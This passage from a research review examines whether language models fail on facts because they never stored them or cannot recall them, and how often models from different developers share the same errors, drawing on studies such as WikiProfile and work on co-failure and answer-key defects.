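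The counts are rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 matching documents contained enough information to answer the question. But a second experiment suggests that the documents do cause the difference. Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on a web corpus, then trained it again without the documents that matched certain questions. The second version did much worse on the questions that had many matching documents. The rare facts were not harder in themselves, since people who were given the relevant Wikipedia text did better on the rare facts than on the common ones. Models that were given the right paragraph showed the same pattern.

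Larger models did better on rare facts, but the gains were so slow that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, over five million times as many as BLOOM has. They also doubted that a different corpus would help. The rankings of facts by number of matching documents correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 across five training corpora, so a fact that is rare in one developer's text is probably rare in another's.

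In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with 14,000 questions, measuring each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, an open model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, because a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name.

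Both teams asked questions and counted correct answers. A fact that a model had stored but couldn't recall would have counted as missing.

### Testing one fact about Oasis

The WikiProfile paper uses the example that the British band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test whether a model encodes this fact, Calderon and colleagues would give it the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the club's name, and ask it to finish the sentence, which resembles what it did in training. Models trained as assistants sometimes continue with something else that is true, so another version of the test keeps the opening but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the club. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, because otherwise it might work out a fact it had not stored.

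To test recall, they ask the model four questions without showing it the article. Two ask for the club, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?", and two ask which band played its first gig there. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. The article names the band before the club, so the questions about the band reverse its order. Models often do worse on such reversed questions, a weakness called the reversal curse.

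The model answers everything eight times, and another model grades the answers:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the article. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues ask the questions both with and without reasoning, which gives five possible profiles. The table shows what each profile would mean for the Oasis fact and how many of the 2,150 tested facts fit it for three of the models.

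| Profile | What the model can do | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Complete the article and answer the questions immediately | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning | Complete the article, but answer the questions only after reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Complete the article, but not answer the questions even after reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
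| Encoding failure | Neither | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Answer the questions after reasoning, but not complete the article | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

A model with the last profile might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played their early gigs at the Boardwalk.

### What the models stored and recalled

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. (The paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%.) Reasoning recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65%. Reasoning helped with at most a fifth of the facts that a model had not encoded.

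All 13 models are from Google or OpenAI and date from 2025. Current models may encode more of the facts, though newer models don't always do better on this test. GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts, slightly fewer than GPT-5.

The scoring makes the gap between encoding and recall look larger, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of the facts it had encoded. This falls to 17% if we count only the questions that present the fact in the same direction as the article.

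Those remaining failures are more surprising because the model had already given the correct answer when it had the article's opening, and failed only when it had the question alone. The questions' wording doesn't explain this, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between Wikipedia's phrasing and everyday phrasing.

Calderon and colleagues also asked the reverse questions as multiple choice. The models did about as well on these as on the direct questions, and nine of the 13 did better. The researchers conclude that the models have stored the link between band and club in both directions but can't recall it in one of them. But a model that had stored the link in only one direction might also answer correctly, by checking for each of the four bands whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk.

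Across four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, quotes Calderon on the usual remedies of larger models and more data: "Both are expensive, and if the facts are already encoded, neither helps."

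The Gemma results don't fully support this. The smallest version directly recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47%. Larger versions were better at recall, but they had also encoded so many more facts that the number they couldn't recall still went up.

### Guessing from the article's opening

A model might pass the encoding test by guessing, without having stored the fact. If the opening of the article says that Oasis formed in Manchester, a model that has never come across the band's first gig could name a well-known Manchester club and be right. It would then probably fail the four questions, which provide fewer clues, and the fact would wrongly count as a recall failure.

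Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model reject facts that are easy to guess, for example that a strait with a Persian name borders Iran. Only 36% of the candidate facts passed both this check and the checks for ambiguity. But the instructions include an example of a good fact that looks fairly easy to guess. It describes a stadium in Athens that fell out of use in ancient times and was later refurbished, and the expected answer is that it hosted the first modern Olympics.

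The smallest Gemma model gives a rough idea of how often a model can pass the encoding test by guessing from simple clues. It passed for 14% of the facts, and it had presumably stored some of those. GPT-5 could guess much better, though, because it has stored far more about bands and stadiums. A stricter pass mark doesn't rule out guessing either. Encoding stayed close to its maximum in the strongest models when Calderon and colleagues required a grade above 0.99, but a model that guesses confidently may well give the same answer all eight times.

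A better check would run the encoding test on articles about events after a model's training ended, since every correct answer would then have to be a guess or an inference. Calderon and colleagues do not report such a check.

The strongest evidence that models store facts they cannot recall directly comes from the facts they recovered through reasoning, which were 15% of the total for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-5. The model had no article to guess from and had to produce both the club and the band. The facts that each model failed to recall even with reasoning, 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12% for GPT-5, are weaker evidence because some may be lucky guesses on the encoding test.

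### How reasoning recovers a fact

Recalling where Oasis first played does not require several steps of logic, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons it does, mainly through experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of work for each word or piece of a word it processes, so a longer text gives it more chances to find the answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The benefit shrank once the filler became very long. When the model had many attempts at each question, filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

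The content of the reasoning also matters, because related facts can lead a model to the one it needs. When Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and named the tenth correctly. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when they gave it this list with the answer removed. When they instead gave it meaningless filler of about the same length, it named the seventh king. The opening of a Wikipedia article may help in the same way, by surrounding the missing fact with related ones.

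Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because it may get those facts wrong too. When all the facts in the reasoning were correct, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because models make more errors in both the facts and the final answer on difficult questions. A smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

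Training can also improve a model's recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. On trivia questions, it scored 45.2% without reasoning and 60.1% with it. They then trained the model by rewarding correct answers to other trivia questions, and its score rose to 70.0%.

On SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, the same training raised the score only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The model may never have stored most of those facts, in which case training it to recall them would not help. Ma and Hewitt did not test whether the model had stored them, so it is also possible that it had and the training still did not enable it to recall them.

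### What remains of the earlier view

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia articles in their study with facts from the most-read fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two groups differed much more in recall than in encoding.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-read articles | Most-read articles | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled directly, of those encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
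| Recalled with or without reasoning, of those encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

A wrong answer about an obscure Wikipedia subject is therefore no longer good evidence that a frontier model never learned the fact. The estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters also looks too pessimistic. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about four fifths of the facts from the least-read articles, and although Google does not publish the model's size, it is surely far smaller than that. The comparison is loose because the facts in the two studies may not be equally rare.

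But how often a fact appears in text still seems to affect whether models store it. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and 0.5% of those from the most-read ones. The gap is only five percentage points, but it means that facts from the least-read articles were about eleven times as likely to be missing. That ratio is very uncertain because each group had only about 430 facts, of which roughly 24 and two were missing.

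The earlier studies' main finding, that models answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately, also stands. The new results change the explanation for it in the largest models, but the old explanation still holds for small ones. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters failed to encode more than half of the facts, so a person running a model of that size on a laptop can expect many facts to be missing. Giving the model the relevant text, as Kandpal and colleagues suggest, helps in either case if the text exists.

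### Facts that were never on Wikipedia

Every fact in WikiProfile comes from the first paragraph or so of a Wikipedia article. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the least-read articles cover subjects that somebody considered worth an encyclopedia entry. Calderon and colleagues also used web search to check that each question had a single clear answer and dropped the facts that failed, which further favored well-documented facts.

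In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) write that frontier models "encode nearly all facts". This is true of the facts they tested, but the paper includes a warning that the findings may not hold for other kinds of text. Chichewa speakers in Malawi, whose language barely appears in the regional count of FineWeb-2, know a great deal that is probably not on Wikipedia.

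The encoding test also needs a written source, because the tester has to cut a text off just before the fact. Nobody can run the test on the Neeruganti elders' knowledge of the flow between two lakes in Bengaluru if no one has written it down. A company could run it on its own maintenance logs, but a model that has never processed the logs could only guess the missing facts. Better recall wouldn't help in either case. Somebody has to record the knowledge or give the model access to the records.

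The distinction is more useful where some text exists but models do badly, as with Igbo customs. The CAB-Igbo results don't show whether the models had stored these customs but couldn't recall them. A tester who found a public English page about one of the customs could cut it off before the explanation and ask the models to continue. If they completed it correctly but did much worse on similar pages written after their training, they would probably have stored the custom and need help recalling it. If they failed, more text about Igbo customs would be the better remedy.

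## Mistakes shared by models from different developers

People who doubt one model's answer often ask another company's model the same question. Software runs similar checks on a large scale by having one model grade another or several models vote. These checks catch an error only if the other models don't also make it.

Some researchers count shared errors, where two or more models give the same wrong answer. Others calculate error correlation, the degree to which two models tend to be wrong on the same questions, or the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Nearly all the large studies use mathematics, science, forecasting or general exam questions. People have written a lot about these subjects, so the studies are better evidence of how often models share errors than of whether missing text causes them.

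### How often two wrong models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used recorded answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

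Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because people who write exam questions include wrong options that look right. The nine practitioners in the fault-diagnosis test also favored the same wrong answers, so shared errors can arise without training on web text.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer there about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points.

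The study doesn't establish why accurate models agree more. Weak models probably get many questions wrong by guessing, and their guesses scatter over the wrong options. Strong models answer most of those questions correctly, so a larger share of their errors probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

The other likely reason is mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 questions out of 1,000. If two weak models are both marked wrong on the same 300 questions, those 20 make up at most 7% of their joint errors. If two strong models are both marked wrong on the same 50, the 20 make up 40%, and the models give the same answer to them because both are right.

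Models from different companies may also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models, but agreement this close suggests that they are connected.

Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another, because the grader accepts any wrong answer that it would also have given. On HELM, the grading models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Shared errors may also partly explain why Gemini gave the Igbo explanations much higher marks for accuracy than the linguist did.

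### From error rates to false agreement

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims, and the first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. The rate of false agreement follows from basic statistics.

If the models' errors are unrelated, both accept a given claim with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂. If the same claims tend to fool both models, the rate is higher, and the difference is the covariance of their errors:

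false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance

The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Each verdict on a false claim is either an error, which counts as 1, or correct, which counts as 0. The standard deviation of such a variable is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the covariance is *ρ* times the two standard deviations:

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

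If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims (0.10 × 0.05). The overlap can't exceed 5%, the second model's own error rate. Two models with these error rates could therefore share ten times as many errors as another pair with the same rates.

The table shows some values in between. The last column gives the share of the better model's errors that the other model would expose by disagreeing.

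| Error correlation | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (full overlap) | 5.0% | 0% |

Full overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.69 rather than 1 because the worse model also makes errors that the better one doesn't. False agreement could fall below 0.5% if the models tended to accept different false claims, but that was uncommon in the pairs Gorbett and colleagues tested.

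### Pairing models from different families

A common way to reduce shared errors is to choose models from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. Their main results come from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to predict whether a claim is true. They built one type of probe from the averages of those numbers for true and for false claims, and the other with logistic regression.

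| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, averages method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, averages method | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic method | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic method | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With the averages method, pairing models from different families reduced error correlation by more than a quarter but reduced false agreement by less than a tenth. With the logistic method, false agreement didn't fall.

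According to the formula, the benefit is so small because about half of the false agreement comes from error rates alone and would remain even if the models' errors were completely unrelated. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these were less accurate than average, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them. With the averages method, the part of false agreement that comes from correlation was 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them, while the part that comes from error rates alone was 4.9% within families and 5.1% across them.

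Even the small fall with the averages method was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second model would learn more from testing the pair than from knowing who developed each model. The study did not include the leading commercial models, and it switched off reasoning in the tested models that had it, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

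### Checking opposite claims without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both share an error.

When two models both accept two contradictory claims, they agree on at least one false claim, so the share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for their rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both also accept the true claim, which establishes a false agreement rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the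 same as a correct verdict without an answer key.

The check finds fewer of the shared errors when models answer more consistently, and consistent models are the ones people would most want to use. When the models answered in words, they said yes far too readily, which made contradictions common. After the researchers corrected for this, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set of claims. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%.

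This is a serious limitation for the gaps described in earlier sections, where a model often has a common but wrong answer in place of the correct one. For example, models repeatedly translated "jhingi", a word for ridge gourd, as prawn. Two models that had learned this wrong meaning would accept "jhingi means prawn" and reject "jhingi does not mean prawn". Their answers would be consistent, so the check would not detect the error.

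### Questions that every model failed

With more than two models, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate how often all of them fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this with three models. The table illustrates the proof with two imaginary tests of four questions each.

| Question | Wrong on test 1 | Wrong on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
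| 2 | A and B | Only A |
| 3 | A and C | Only B |
| 4 | B and C | Only C |

On both tests, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models fails exactly one question together. The two tests therefore have the same error rates and correlations. But for every question on test 1, at least one model is right, while all three fail question 1 on test 2.

Chen measured co-failure among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Every model attempted 330 of the problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%). A system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could therefore get at most 94.8% of these 330 problems right. With so few cases, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

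A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%. The measured rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4. (An earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable measure of correlation and put the ratio at 32.) The prediction was exact for groups of two and became less accurate as groups grew, as would be expected if every AI model fails on the same few problems for a common reason.

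Other tests gave very different rates.

| Questions | Models | Failed by all |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| GPQA Diamond, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The last two rows use the same collection of graduate-level science questions, so the difference between them can't come from the subject. Part of it comes from guessing. If none of the 52 models knows the answer to a four-option question and all of them guess, the chance that they are all wrong is about one in three million (0.75⁵²). So even if the models never all fail the same question on a multiple-choice test (no co-failure), that doesn't show that any of them knew the answers.

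The 12.7% is uncertain too, because other language models graded the written answers. That rate comes from a vote among five graders. It would be 3.8% if one grader's approval were enough, and 24.1% if all five had to approve.

### Faulty answer keys and faulty grading

A model can be marked wrong without having made a mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates real model errors from grader errors (software rejects a correct answer written in another form) and benchmark errors (the question or the official answer is defective). Grader and benchmark errors can make every model appear to fail the same question.

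The 17 problems in MATH-500 are about ten more than the correlations predicted. Ten problems are 3% of the test, and other mathematics tests have defects at almost that rate. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and nine ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *UGMathBench* (2025) estimates that 2.7% of its university problems cannot be solved as written, for example because a variable is undefined. Chen does not report checking the MATH-500 answer key, so defects could account for much of the excess.

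Agreement between models on an answer that contradicts the answer key usually doesn't mean the key is wrong. In *Physics* (2025), a collection of university problems, two models from the same family gave the same answer and contradicted the key 168 times. The researchers checked 157 of these answers and confirmed only six errors in the key. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) treats such agreement only as a reason for people to inspect a question before its release.

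A comparison with another study raises more doubt about the 5.2%. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B attempt each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 twelve times. It solved 98.6% of them at least once, leaving seven unsolved. Chen's pool also included a version of Qwen3-235B, yet all 67 models failed 17 problems. Qwen must have solved at least ten of those 17 at least once in Liu's study.

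Some of the ten problems may just have been hard, since twelve attempts give a model more chances than one. But the best model in Chen's pool solved only 83.6% of the problems, while the most common answer from Liu's panel of four models was right on 95.6%. Chen's grading software or limit on answer length may have kept the models from getting credit for many problems they could solve. In any case, knowledge missing from all the models can't explain a failure on a problem that one of them can solve.

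Chen's programming test is better protected against faulty answer keys, because it includes only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grading software. All 18 models still failed five of the 63 problems. Faulty keys also can't fully explain correlated errors between pairs of models, because Gorbett and colleagues found clear correlations on simple, carefully checked statements with almost no labeling errors.

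Liu also counted how often the panel's four models, all from different developers, gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of questions in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The MATH-500 figure is low because models that get a problem wrong rarely arrive at the same number.

The multiple-choice figures are doubtful. The panel's most common answer was right on only 46% of MMLU-Pro questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's members, scored 85% on a sample of the same exam in Chen's tests. If Liu's software marked many correct answers wrong, models that agreed on the right answer would count as sharing an error.

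### Forecasts and a textbook problem

Models' errors seem to be most highly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like one forecaster with some random variation.

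These numbers are much less striking than they look, because of how the study defines an error:

error = predicted probability − outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not)

Both models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, so the errors would be correlated even if the predictions were not. Suppose half the events happen, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Two forecasters make predictions that are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04). Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than any correlation Spiro found between the models.

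All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common tendency. Comparing the models' predictions with each other, separately for events that did and didn't happen, would show more clearly how similar the models are.

A test in environmental science gives a clearer example of one error made by many models. For *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 textbook problems and had models write and run a program to solve each one. They tested nine models, most with reasoning both on and off, for 16 versions in total. Each version attempted every problem three times.

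One problem was about effective gravity, which combines the Earth's gravitational pull with the effect of its rotation. Of 48 attempts, 27 gave the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have accepted it. The researchers checked for errors in the answer key and other ways to read the question before treating this as a real failure. On another problem, about the density of water vapor, 21 attempts left out the same factor.

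Ran and colleagues attribute many of the models' failures to poor judgment rather than missing knowledge. To test this, they changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method no longer worked, and calculated in advance the answer a model would get by using it anyway. In the clearest case, seven of nine model versions gave the predicted wrong answer. Many of the models could solve the original problems, so they had the basic knowledge but used the usual method where it no longer worked.

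Shared text may still be responsible for such errors. Textbooks and websites often repeat the usual method and seldom discuss the exceptions, so models from any developer are trained much more on the usual method. The shared errors would then result from how often the text repeats that method, as well as from what the text leaves out.

### Whether missing text is the cause

Missing text is a plausible cause of shared errors. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rare in one training corpus tend to be rare in others, so developers who never exchange data can still have the same gaps. But the studies above don't isolate this cause. Spiro, for example, lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar model design as possible causes, but doesn't test any of them.

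Similar training methods could make models share habits, such as saying yes too readily or starting to calculate as soon as a question contains numbers. Whether two models come from the same company or family makes only a modest difference to how many errors they share. If methods specific to one company were the main cause, models from different companies would share far fewer errors than they do. Most of the correlation must therefore come from something common to the whole industry, which could be training methods as easily as web text.

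Models can also make correlated errors because a question is difficult, even when the text has no gap. Every model has many chances to make a mistake in a long calculation, and a popular misconception can mislead models whose training text also contains the correct answer. Models can also fail to recall facts they have stored, as the Wikipedia tests showed, so they may all get a fact wrong even though they have all learned it.

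The effects of missing text have to be studied using subjects that little has been written about. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, many of them obscure. One question was whether Adlam, a West African script from the 1980s, runs from right to left. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates would predict only five or six such cases.

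Fukui concludes that the shared errors come from the web text that all four models learned from. However, with only two possible answers, wrong answers always match, so any question that is hard for all four models counts as a shared error. Wrong "yes" answers were about four times as common as wrong "no" answers, which could reflect the same bias toward "yes" that appeared in the tests of true and false claims. A single question, whether a script was "used for religion", produced 44% of the shared errors, and experts can reasonably disagree on its answer.

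Without that question, 97 shared errors remain, and the models still wrongly answered yes more often than no. The models were most alike in which of the ten features they got wrong, but they differed considerably in which scripts they knew well. If a shortage of text about particular scripts were the main cause, the models would probably do badly on much the same scripts.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested 28 models on riddles from many communities and found a clearer relationship between the amount of text and failure. The table groups the communities by how many pages Common Crawl has in their language.

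| Pages in Common Crawl | Riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| High | 37.0% |
| Medium | 30.8% |
| Low | 18.0% |
| Extremely low | 12.7% |

In each of the eight hardest communities, all African or Indonesian, between 15 and 25 of the models scored below 10%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged only about 40% in these communities, roughly half their overall scores. We would expect this pattern if scarce text made models fail on the same communities.

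A model may also handle a small language badly, or some communities' riddles may be harder for it, so the pattern doesn't prove that missing web text causes the errors. Communities within each group differed a lot, and two of the hardest eight don't fit the pattern. Swahili has a medium number of pages, and Sudanese Arabic counts as high because the page count covers all Arabic. The Arabic case may support the explanation, since most Arabic text is not about Sudan.

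Low scores also don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of local cultural facts in several languages, every model's most common error was to mistake one cultural symbol for another, often by naming one that is better known worldwide. Models that replace a local answer with the most familiar alternative may well choose the same one, but the published breakdown counts only types of error, so it doesn't show whether their answers matched.

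### Searching for the pattern that missing knowledge would leave

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (July 2026), Ali looked directly for traces of missing knowledge in models' errors. Ali reasoned that a model lacking a piece of knowledge should fail every question that needs it, so across many models, the answers to those questions should tend to be right or wrong together. For example, if three questions require knowing how a particular court works, models that know this would get all three right, and the others would get all three wrong, apart from lucky guesses.

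Ali gave 24 models 500 questions from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, and looked for groups of questions where models that got one right tended to get the others right too. Differences in overall skill also produce this pattern, because strong models do better on almost everything, so Ali used simulations to estimate how much of it those differences could explain.

The largest remaining pattern came from the letter of the correct answer. When Ali reordered a question's options so that the correct answer moved from B to C, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. Much of this was due to one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. This made it look as if the model had the knowledge for questions whose correct answer was A and lacked it for the rest.

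Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. A model that always guesses the same letter can't do this. Only a weak pattern remained, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. It disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two pairs of near-identical models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

This is good evidence that patterns in errors can look like missing knowledge but have another cause. It is weaker evidence that the models shared no knowledge gaps. In simulations, the method nearly always detected a second skill that affected 125 science and mathematics questions as strongly as overall skill did. When the second skill's effect was half as strong, the method detected it only about a fifth of the time. A gap that affects three or four questions would be much harder to find.

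The method also uses only questions that some models get right and others get wrong, because the rest can't show which models differ. If all 24 models lack a piece of knowledge, they will probably all fail the questions that need it, and those questions drop out of the analysis. The method can therefore find gaps that only some models have, but it would miss most gaps that all of them share. General exam questions are also unlikely to reveal shared gaps, which would show up more often in questions that people write from unpublished or oral sources.

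## Tests that reveal missing knowledge and ways to collect it

Most testers take their answers from published pages, so every fact in their tests is already in public text. A model that gets a fact wrong may never have learned it or may be unable to recall it, but the error can't show that the web lacks it. The Wikipedia and industrial tests both have this limitation. Quality checks often make it worse, because testers like to confirm each answer with a web search and drop the questions they can't confirm, which are the ones most likely to reveal a gap.

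Comparing models doesn't reliably reveal missing knowledge, because when none of them has learned a fact, several may give the same common wrong answer, which looks like agreement on a correct one. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which model is right, or whether any is. The paired-claim check needs no answer key, but it misses errors that models make consistently. The tester eventually needs an answer from someone who knows it from experience.

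### Disputed facts from discarded pages

ElephantBench comes close to the limit of what a test built from web pages can reveal. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for facts in the pages that developers' quality filters discard. They ran such a filter on a public web corpus and kept only the low-scoring documents. A language model then compared documents on the same subject and picked out pairs that disagreed about a detail, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910.

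Another model wrote 8,254 candidate questions from 4,127 of these disagreements. A search agent looked for independent support for both answers to each question, and people reviewed the results. This left 1,094 questions from 402 separate disagreements, so the test is less varied than one might expect from the number of questions.

The models answered without looking anything up and were told to give every value they remembered if reputable sources differed. An answer counted as complete only if it included both accounts and no errors. The table shows five of the 32 models.

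| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.9% | 42.5% | 51.7% |

The best models nearly always gave one of the two accounts but left out the other about half the time. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both. One of these questions was about the price of the Freedom 251, a very cheap Indian smartphone, which one source reported as about $4 and another as $7. Twenty-four models gave only one of these prices, almost always the lower one.

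Some of the missing accounts matter little. Mother Teresa was born on August 26 and baptized the next day, so a model that gives only the first date answers correctly but gets only partial credit. Another question pairs an early vote count from New Zealand's parliament with the corrected count. The scores therefore partly measure how well models remember mistaken accounts.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, so the model had stored some of the rarer accounts but failed to recall them. How often the rarer account appears in text also seems to matter. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their corpus that supported each account. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the rarer account was associated with a 15.1-point higher share of complete answers, while the same increase for the more common account was associated with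 a 4.0-point lower share. These are only correlations, and the models were trained on a different corpus, but they suggest that more text repeating the common account would not help.

ElephantBench measures knowledge that is rare on the web rather than absent from it, because both accounts had to appear on reliable public pages.

### Questions from people who need the answers

Samiksha is a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam that starts from what people want to know. Karya, the company behind the recipe collection, built it in the summer of 2025 with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*).

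Indian communities influenced both the questions and the scoring. Five health organizations that work with local communities explained what people ask and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions on those topics. They earned 10 rupees per question, so all 810 cost less than $100. Interviews, training and coordination took much more effort, and the five organizations worked without pay.

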